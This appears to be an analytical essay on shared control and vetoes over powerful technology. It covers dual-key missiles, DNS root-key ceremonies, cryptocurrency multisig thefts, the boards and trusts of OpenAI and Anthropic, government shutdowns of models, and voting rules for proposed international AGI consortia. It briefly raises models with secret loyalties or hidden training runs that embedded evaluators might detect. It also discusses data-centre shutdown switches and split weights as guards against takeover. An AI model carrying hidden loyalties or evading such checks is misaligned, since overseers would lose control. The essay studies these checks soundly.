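From 1959 to 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of 60 American Thor missiles based in Britain. The Royal Air Force operated the missiles, while the United States kept custody of their nuclear warheads. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each officer would act only on orders from his own government, so neither government could launch a Thor with an armed warhead on its own unless it seized the other's key or got around the lock. Of the nuclear arrangements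 here, this is the closest to shared control between independent parties. But in those four years the two governments never disagreed over an actual launch, so nobody knows how the arrangement would have worked if they had.

Britain later accepted a weaker arrangement for the American cruise missiles that arrived in the 1980s. It had no key, and Margaret Thatcher's government relied on a longstanding understanding that any use of the bases in an emergency would be a joint decision. Critics demanded a physical key because the understanding could not prevent a launch.

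Physical possession can undermine a formal veto too. In 1960 American visitors to an air base in Europe found German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear weapons, guarded by a single American sentry with a rifle. The United States formally had full control of the weapons, but in practice its veto depended on that sentry. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that holding a weapon was no longer enough to use it. An AI developer whose model runs in another party's data centre has a similar problem, and no equally good lock yet exists for a running model.

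### The key at the root of the internet's names

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. It uses digital signatures to stop forgers from giving false answers. Each signature depends on another one higher up, and the chain ends at a single root key. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, has managed this key since it came into use in 2010.

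ICANN keeps copies of the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Each site has seven outside volunteers from the internet community, and staff can normally use the devices only when at least three volunteers attend. Each volunteer holds the physical key to a locked box, and the boxes contain the smart cards that activate the devices. A separate group of seven people holds cards for recovering the key if both sites fail, and any five of them are enough.

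The volunteers are more independent than any approver inside an AI company, because they live in different countries and work for different employers. They can also see what they approve. Each ceremony follows a published script, auditors attend, and ICANN broadcasts it live. Participants read out the fingerprint of the data to be signed and compare it with their own copy.

A single organisation, ICANN, still runs the procedure. It selects the volunteers, writes the script and owns the buildings and the safes. When a lock failed in February 2020, it had a safe drilled open. Two months later, when the pandemic prevented travel, volunteers posted their keys to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony by video. The staff also prepared signatures for several later periods to delay the next ceremony. For a time, ICANN's staff physically held everything needed to use the root key. They did this openly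 and with the volunteers' consent, and there is no sign that they abused it. But the volunteers' veto depends largely on publicity, since ICANN would find it hard to use the key secretly and discovery would ruin its reputation.

The veto would also be hard to use. Any three of the seven volunteers at a site are enough, so five would have to refuse at each site, or ten of the fourteen in total. The signatures expire after some weeks or months, and if nobody renewed them, name lookups would begin to fail for the many networks that check signatures. Withholding consent in protest would harm internet users long before it harmed ICANN. That makes deadlock very unlikely and gives the volunteers little bargaining power.

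An AI developer could copy this arrangement only in part. The root key is tiny, and the device can produce signatures without ever revealing it. Staff use the key about four times a year, so people can gather to supervise each use. They couldn't do that for every request to an AI model that answers millions a day, but they could for rare events such as approving a new version.

### What cryptocurrency losses show

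Many cryptocurrency systems use k-of-n rules to protect money. A wallet may require several signatures for each payment, and some projects let holders of a digital token vote on changes. Public ledgers record what happens, so the failures are unusually well documented. Thefts attract far more attention than the many wallets that nobody has robbed, so these cases show how approval rules fail but not how often.

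| Case | Approval rule | Who could supply the approvals | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 validators | One company, through its own four and one it had borrowed | $540 million when stolen |
| Beanstalk, April 2022 | Two-thirds of votes, for emergency changes | One borrower, for a few moments | $182 million |
| Multichain, July 2023 | A key split among several servers | Whoever controlled the chief executive's cloud account | $125 million |
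| Bybit, February 2025 | Several company signatories | Bybit's staff, who all relied on the same software | $1.5 billion |

Ronin, a network built for an online game, required five of its nine validators to approve transfers of money in and out. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine. In late 2021 a fifth, belonging to an organisation of players, gave Sky Mavis temporary permission to sign on its behalf during a busy period. The arrangement ended, but nobody withdrew the permission. Attackers who broke into Sky Mavis could therefore produce all five signatures, so the five-approval rule gave no more protection than one company's security. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not withdraw money. The FBI later blamed a North Korean group.

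Ronin responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine validators. An attacker would then need to control more validators, but the number needed to block a transfer fell from five to two. If several validators still depended on one company, that company's failure would stop all transfers.

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency, let holders of its tokens vote on changes to its rules. Ordinary proposals took about a week, but two-thirds of the votes could put an emergency change into effect after a day. Someone borrowed enough money to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes, approved a proposal that sent them the project's $182 million in reserves, and repaid the loan almost at once. They kept less than half of the money, and most of the rest went on fees and repaying the loan. The vote was valid under the rules, and the proposal had been visible to everyone for a day. The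 designers had assumed that anyone with so many votes would have a lasting stake in the project. That assumption is no safer when a company lends or sells voting shares in an AI system.

Multichain, a service that moved money between cryptocurrency networks, had split its key among several servers so that no single server could sign. In July 2023, after large sums had left its accounts without explanation, the team disclosed that all the servers ran under the personal cloud account of its chief executive, whom Chinese police had detained in May. Splitting the key had not divided control among several people. Shared control failed in both of the ways it can, because whoever had the account could act alone, while the remaining staff could neither protect the money nor keep the service running.

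Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025, which was then the largest theft of its kind. Several people, including the chief executive, had to sign the transaction, and all of them did. Their screens showed a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but they were approving a change to the wallet's rules that gave the attackers control of it. The signatories were honest, but they all relied on the same outside software to see what they were signing, so adding more of them would not have helped. The company would have been safer if one signatory had checked the request with different software on a different machine, and if changing the wallet's rules had required a slower procedure than making a payment.

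People who approve decisions about AI systems may find it harder than Bybit's staff did to see what they are approving. They can compare a model's fingerprint with a stored copy in seconds, but to approve a training run they must judge code and data that no one person could read in full. They will probably rely on summaries, increasingly written by AI. If the person asking for approval controls the system that writes the summary, extra signatures add very little protection.

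## Can a board, a trust or a government stop an AI company's leaders?

Rules that make employees get a colleague's approval do little to bind a company's leaders. Someone else has to be able to dismiss them or forbid what they want to do. In most companies that is the board of directors, which answers to shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed this arrangement to give power to people with no financial stake, and OpenAI's was the first to face a crisis.

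### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return, while the non-profit's board kept control of the whole organisation. Microsoft invested about $13 billion but had no seat on that board. On paper, a majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor had a vote.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the chair, Greg Brockman, who also worked at the company. On Friday 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day. Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back, but it refused and late on Sunday appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive.

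Within hours Microsoft announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

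Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left, and two new directors joined the one who stayed. Altman returned to the board in March 2024, after a law firm's review found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal.

The board's vote to remove Altman failed, without anyone overruling it, because he had another way to lead the same people. Wu and colleagues' method is to list every route to an action. Here there were two routes to running the team that built OpenAI's models, and the board could block only the one that needed its approval. The other went through Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's compute, had a licence to most of its technology and could hire its staff.

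Two other things weakened the board. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without Altman. The directors also gave almost no reasons for firing him, so staff who might have sided with them had little reason to. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. We can't know whether saying so at the time would have changed the result.

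The same dispute could go differently at a company where AI systems do most of the work. Altman's supporters won by threatening to leave, and an AI workforce cannot walk out. Whoever could give the systems orders would have the advantage. The board's vote would count for much more than it did in 2023 if the board had that control, and for even less if the chief executive did.

### What the non-profit kept in 2025

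In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its non-profit would no longer control the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. When the restructuring was completed in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

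The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can make the company halt a model's release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. These are strong formal powers. Two attorneys general can also go to court if OpenAI breaks its undertakings.

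But when the restructuring took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee. To dismiss the company's directors, the Foundation's directors would have had to vote themselves off the company's board. Delaware's attorney general required that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year, though two directors who objected could still be outvoted.

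The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company it oversees. Its shares, worth about $130 billion in October 2025, pay for its charitable work. The old board had less at stake when it dismissed Altman, and it still agreed to his return within five days. The committee's power over releases is probably more useful than the power to dismiss leaders, because it can act on one model without removing anybody. It would help less against a leader who used a model only inside the company.

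### Whom Anthropic's trust appoints

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and designed a different safeguard. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in September 2023, describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of share, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. That number was to grow to a majority within four years. Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and the trustees have elected their successors since then.

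Anthropic's trust cannot give the company orders. The company must notify it of certain major actions, and the trust works mainly through the directors it elects, who can dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* likewise reports that the 2026 prospectus gives the trust no direct power over the chief executive's job. But Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block major decisions, under rules that Anthropic has not disclosed. Both accounts can be right if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects.

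By October 2026 the trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but only three of its four were in place. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's directors had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei and a director elected by investors. With three directors on each side and a charter that lets the chief executive break ties, the trust's directors could have lost every contested vote during those five months. Nothing suggests that the trustees were prevented from filling the seat or that the board split along these lines.

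The trustees' independence matters as much as their number of seats. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees in October 2026, including the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and one vacancy. The vacancy dates from August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but a trustee who might later want a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. A ban on such moves for a few years would remove that reason.

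### Who can change the trust

Stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" and justifies it by saying that the trust is an experiment that might go wrong. The required supermajority grows as the trust gains power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) lists two other ways to make an amendment. Trustees can agree on one with stockholders, or with directors until the trust can elect a majority of the board, when it would in effect be negotiating with its own appointees.

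*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that nobody outside the company knows how large the supermajority must be, or whether a few big investors could assemble it. It also notes that the company and some groups of stockholders can enforce the trust's founding agreement. loops found nothing in the company's charter that lets other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026.

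The risk from the failsafe depends heavily on the share of votes it requires. A determined group of investors might gather two-thirds of the votes, but if the threshold is 90%, almost any large shareholder can protect the trust by refusing. The failsafe also puts pressure on trustees before anyone uses it, because they may avoid a confrontation that would prompt investors to abolish their powers.

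### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company created another special share at the same time, so the listing left outside investors with less influence, whereas a listing usually gives them more.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US financial regulator, the new share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the trust does not elect. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder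 LLC’*. Four founders can therefore settle any ordinary shareholder vote, even if every other investor opposes them.

Reports differ on who elects the seventh director. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article, reports that the trust elects only three by itself and nominates the seventh, whom nobody can appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee.

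| Board seats | Who filled them in early October 2026 | Who fills them after the listing, according to the Associated Press |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Common shareholders (two seats) and preferred investors (one seat) | Shareholders in general, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes |
| Three | The trust | The trust |
| One | The trust (vacant) | The trust nominates, and the nominating committee must consent |

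On this account, the trust and the committee share control of the seventh seat, since they must agree on who holds it. If they cannot agree, the seat stays empty by default and the other six directors can split evenly. If the chief executive still breaks ties under the new charter, as he did under the old one, the founders could get a majority by rejecting every nominee.

Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

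The founders' new votes could also affect the failsafe, depending on whether the special share counts towards the supermajority. If the threshold were 75% and the share counted, other investors, with 49.9% of the votes, could not reach it without the founders, and the founders would need half of those investors' votes to reach it. If only ordinary shares counted, the founders would hold about 13% of the votes, too little to block a 75% majority. They would then need more support from other investors to use the failsafe, and those investors could use it without them.

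A stock market listing also makes caution more expensive. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing and other infrastructure at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year, against $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Directors who wanted to stop selling a model for six months would have to explain how the company would pay these bills. Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up opportunities, which gives the directors legal cover but doesn't help the company pay.

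Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust cannot determine the directors' everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of them if it disagrees. Even so, the trust has an advantage that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023, because it can replace its three directors one at a time over years and doesn't need to dismiss anyone suddenly. Nobody has yet seen it oppose the founders, so its actual control is unknown.

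### Ben & Jerry's and Meta

Companies outside AI have also promised independent boards some power over their decisions, and some of those promises are old enough to have been tested in serious disputes.

Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed that an independent board would be responsible for the ice-cream maker's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The board chose most of its own members, so Unilever could not fill it with Unilever employees.

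In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling in the territories. The Ben & Jerry's board sued, failed to get an emergency court order, and settled. It sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking its public statements about Gaza. A few months later it accused Unilever of removing the brand's chief executive without the consultation their agreement required. Unilever disputed the claims.

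Unilever then separated its ice-cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became independent in December 2025. That month Magnum said the board's chair no longer met the criteria for serving, and it introduced nine-year term limits that ruled out two other long-serving members. The board's formal powers over the mission stayed the same, but the parent had claimed the power to decide who could exercise them. The board got publicity and a settlement from its contract, but the parent could wait, sell the part of the business in dispute, and pay lawyers for longer than the board could.

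Meta created its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, to review the company's decisions to remove or keep content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's recommendations on general policy but must reply to them publicly. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling.

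In 2023, the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board said in April that Meta had acted hastily, but it had no power to stop the changes.

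Meta has generally obeyed its Oversight Board's binding rulings, perhaps because each one has little effect on the company. An AI company could create a similar board with a binding vote on individual releases, but keep the power to decide what counts as a release and how much risk is acceptable. The company might then obey every ruling and still make the important decisions itself.

### When a government can switch a model off

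A government does not depend on a company's staff or money in the way that a board does. In June 2026, US government action took Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, offline for about 18 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also delayed. No company board or trust has publicly done anything comparable to a leading model against management's wishes.

Taking a model offline stops customers from using it, but doesn't by itself stop the developer from running it internally or the government from using it. Officials who blocked everyone else's access while keeping their own would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues list among the three main risk factors for a coup.

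A company can also refuse a government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the US Department of Defense earlier in 2026. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, briefly describes the dispute as a clash over military-use agreements. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to remove the two limits.

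On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Governments normally use such labels against suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. That night OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defence Department and said that it included similar limits. Anthropic sued on 9 March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures on 26 March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation that the department had made under a separate law. By late September Anthropic was signing a voluntary safety agreement with Trump.

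Anthropic's veto covered only its own models, and the department had other suppliers. Such a limit would restrain a government only if every capable developer insisted on it or Congress wrote it into law. The government could not force Anthropic to drop the limits, but it could make keeping them very expensive.

The courts were the only other party that could make binding decisions. The judge in California ruled 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court. Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days. Judges can correct a lasting abuse, but a short intervention may be over before they rule. An official who wants a favour from a company may need only a few days of pressure to get it.

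### Does a government veto share control?

A government veto gives the government and the company shared control over releases if the company can also refuse to release, because both must then agree before a model reaches the public. Davidson and colleagues recommend this two-party arrangement for dangerous deployments, and it would stop some things that no internal board could.

How widely a government veto shares control depends on who in the government decides. If one official can grant or refuse permission, and the president can dismiss that official, the president holds the veto. The president can then ask the company's leaders for things in return for permission, such as a version of its AI without safeguards or the removal of limits in a contract. If the company cannot do without permission, the president may be able to use the veto to give it orders.

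Several safeguards would make a veto harder to misuse. A statute could list the grounds for refusal, so that officials could not refuse because of a political quarrel. A commission with members from both parties and fixed terms could vote on each case. The law could also require officials to give written reasons to a court and to Congress within days. Each of these makes a mistaken or corrupt veto less likely but also slows a justified one, which is a problem if a dangerous model is already in use. Letting one official stop a model for a few days, with a wider group needed to extend the stop, seems a reasonable compromise. It would have limited the damage from a wrongful order in June without removing the power to act quickly.

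### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, a weaker check than a veto. These are outside experts who work within the company and can see more than a finished model. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 12 September, argued for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

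Embedded evaluators could notice a secret loyalty or a hidden training run that a visitor would miss. If they can publish without permission or report to a regulator, they can create consequences for a bad decision. If they can speak only to management, a chief executive who already knows about the problem can ignore them. Neither promise gave evaluators the right to stop a training run.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord under which companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could in principle give the committee a veto by writing one into its own rules, but the board would appoint the committee's members, and at Anthropic the founders and the trust elect the board.

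*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding form of external auditing. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. They would see training processes, governance records and how the company allocates its compute, and they would interview staff. Full reports would go to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, with a shorter version for the public.

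One proposal for auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and the proposal recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors in 2026 could therefore catch an honest company's mistakes far more reliably than deliberate concealment by a leader.

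Their independence rules are stricter than anything the accord is known to require. Auditors would disclose financial ties, companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between the industry and auditing would face a waiting period. Anthropic's trust had no such waiting period in August, when a trustee became an executive.

An audit can work somewhat like a veto if others refuse to proceed without one. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and to decide quickly on insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their cover. A developer that failed its audit could still release its model, but it might lose government contracts. This works best on companies that need government customers. It would do little to restrain a government that wanted an unsafe system for itself.

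The most recent promise came on the day of Anthropic's listing, when Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe and would not bend to "either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but the pledge leaves the decision with him and his colleagues, and no outsider can enforce it except the trust, through its directors.

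### A board that could refuse a training run

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a much stronger body. She considers a future in which the US government brings the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas, into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. Under her proposal, Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or refuse the project's main decisions.

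The board would vote at four kinds of checkpoint: before a model's main training begins, after it ends, before anyone uses the model internally, and before the model gains access to new systems, data or computing resources. The developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe. The board would need a supermajority to let them continue. On a board of nine with a two-thirds rule, four members could block a training run.

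Silence and disagreement therefore stop the project, which is the right default for a veto on dangerous steps. The checkpoint before internal use also closes a gap in most company rules, which cover only release. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that convincing safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible yet, and concludes that pauses are likely. One objection is that a rival state would keep going during a pause. She wants the project to prepare for negotiations with rivals, but a board under that pressure might accept weaker evidence, and the voting rule would not prevent it.

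Stopping a training run would be easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run through a designated colleague, though longer halts would need more senior approval. The president could also order a halt alone. The board would have the final say on whether to resume. One person acting by mistake or out of malice could therefore delay the project but not push it forward. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that staff might use false alarms as sabotage, and suggests a weaker alternative in which they could only request a pause.

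For security, the data centres would have no connection to outside networks, so the president could not shut anything down remotely and would depend on the designated person to carry out the order. Similarly, the board's refusal would stop a training run only if the people operating the machines obeyed it and the president did not tell them to ignore it.

Congress would therefore have to protect the board's members as well as give them a vote. If the president could appoint all nine and dismiss them at will, he could replace four objectors as easily as a chief executive could replace a head of safety. Fixed terms, staggered appointments, Senate confirmation and a law making it a crime to start a run without the board's approval would all slow him down. But Congress can amend its own laws, and a president whose party controls both chambers might get the board abolished. The board would also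 have only American members, so other countries would have no vote on a project that could affect them as much as it affected Americans, and no way to check that the board was really using its power to refuse.

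## How would an international consortium divide control of an AI project?

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have only American members. An international consortium would give other governments votes too, and perhaps some physical control over the project, such as a share of the model weights or a way to switch off the data centres.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out one of the most detailed plans. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

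MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and does not currently intend to research it further. He published it in case political opinion suddenly shifts and governments want a project quickly. The voting rules are worth checking now because governments in a hurry may copy whatever draft exists.

### Nine founders and one majority

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share secret intelligence, and the other four are important to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and large companies could buy a share in the project and its profits.

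| Holder | Share of equity | Does it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Outside buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries do, companies and individuals do not |

Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, any training run above 10^27 calculations would need the organisation's approval. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

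Countries that don't join but refrain from training such models would be in good standing. They would get cheap access to AI, some equity, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade.

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include the rules the AI learns to follow, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. The draft treaty also lists the choice of developer, enforcement and amendments to the treaty as major decisions.

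The United States would hold a majority by design. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States ran the project day to day. MacAskill thinks that Washington would not accept much less control, and that this arrangement would still be much safer than an American project with no partners.

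### What each founder could do

With 52% of the votes, the United States would decide every ordinary matter alone. Starting a training run and using a model inside the project would be ordinary matters because they aren't on the list of major decisions. They would be subject only to a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes must approve. Permission to train a large model outside the project isn't on the list either, so the United States could allow an American company to train one and refuse the same request from a German company.

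Six of the nine founders would have to agree to any major decision, so any four could block it. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, as could the four chip-making countries. The United States could also do so alone, because everyone else together would have at most 48% of the votes.

Whether the United States would need other countries' votes to reach two-thirds depends on who buys the 23%. If countries bought all of it and the reserved 10% carried votes, the United States would be almost 15 points short. If companies bought all of it, those shares would carry no votes, so the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and would reach two-thirds alone. It would need other countries' votes if countries bought more than one point of the 23.

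The reserved 10% may not carry votes. Even India would receive only about 1% of the equity from it, and a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment. Without the reserved votes, the United States would have 52 of 67, or 78%. Other countries would have to buy more than 11 points before the United States needed anyone else's votes.

The plan's summary and the draft treaty have different rules for major decisions. The summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the founders' agreement, while the treaty requires only the votes. Equity goes on sale in stages, so if unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would start with more than two-thirds of the votes, enough to make major decisions alone under the treaty's rule. These decisions include refusing a country that wants to join, so the United States could keep its two-thirds by keeping out new voters. It could also amend the treaty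 whenever it liked.

The founders' test removes this problem as long as the founders are independent. The United States would need the votes of five of the other eight founders, and it has promised to defend seven of them. It could sway several votes at once by threatening to withdraw that protection or impose tariffs. If five agreed, they and the United States could also amend the treaty to abolish the founders' test, provided they had two-thirds of the votes. Requiring all nine founders to agree to any change in the voting rules would be safer, but it would make mistakes in those rules hard to fix.

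The effect of a deadlock would depend on the decision. If four founders refused to approve a deployment, the model would stay off the market, though the project could still use it internally. If four refused to approve enforcement, a country that had broken the rules would go unpunished. The United States could block enforcement against itself with its own votes, so its partners would need another way to restrain it.

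### Shutdown switches and split weights

MacAskill proposes dividing physical control of the project's computing power, with half in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down, in case the United States takes over the data centres after creating AGI.

If each leader could use a switch alone, any one founder could stop the project. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine had a 5% chance in a given year of using it for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute. The chance that at least one did so would be 37%. Requiring three leaders to act together would make such misuse much rarer, but they would have to agree while the takeover was under way.

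The country where a switch is located could also disable it. In Virginia, for example, American soldiers could guard the building while engineers disconnected the switch. Restarting a data centre isn't on the list of major decisions, so the American majority might even be able to do it legally. The switches would be most useful early, before anyone had copied the weights to other machines.

The weights would be encrypted and split among the founders, if that proves technically feasible, and two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to unlock them. Any six of the eight founders besides the United States could therefore decrypt the weights without its agreement, and they would have half of the computing power to run them on. They would have no right to release the model, because that needs American votes, but they could use it in secret.

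The United States would probably notice this and demand that every unlocking require its share, which would give it a veto over the weights as well. In any case, splitting the weights would no longer restrain the United States once the model was running on American soil.

MacAskill thinks the United States might accept all this in return for money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. He also suggests that a few democracies form a coalition first to bargain together. They could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines. He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks countries would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power.

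### Other designs

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Their proposal focuses on security and on banning such development elsewhere, and does not specify each member's share of the votes. Because MAGIC would have no rivals, those shares would matter even more than in MacAskill's plan.

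In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", build their own models without the United States or China. At the time, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Members would share costs, researchers and a few core facilities, with fewer facilities than member states. The founding members would settle the licensing terms and most of the governance, and appointed managers would have enough freedom to act quickly.

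The United States would have no vote in this partnership but would still have some control over it, because the members would need chips designed by American companies. The budget may also be too small. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. Its notes mention that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, while the blueprint's own figure for that year is $1.1 billion. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members need not match American spending, and that a model slightly behind the best would still protect them from being cut off.

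The proposals in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, build on control of chips. The United States, its allies and companies would train the largest models together. Separately, an International AI Agency would check that each country regulates its developers properly, and countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips.

The second arrangement is stronger than nuclear inspection in that a failed inspection would have an automatic consequence. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods that Belfield compares has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips that a country had already imported would keep working after it lost its certificate. The agency would also give no country a vote on what another country does with a particular model. Belfield assumes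 that progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power, and he says his case would be much weaker if it didn't.

Nick Bostrom's 2025 "open global investment" model is closer to the present arrangement. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments worldwide could buy shares, and the home government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks this is more practical than a new international organisation if AGI arrives soon. But wide ownership doesn't guarantee shared control. At Anthropic, for example, the founders hold a majority of shareholder votes.

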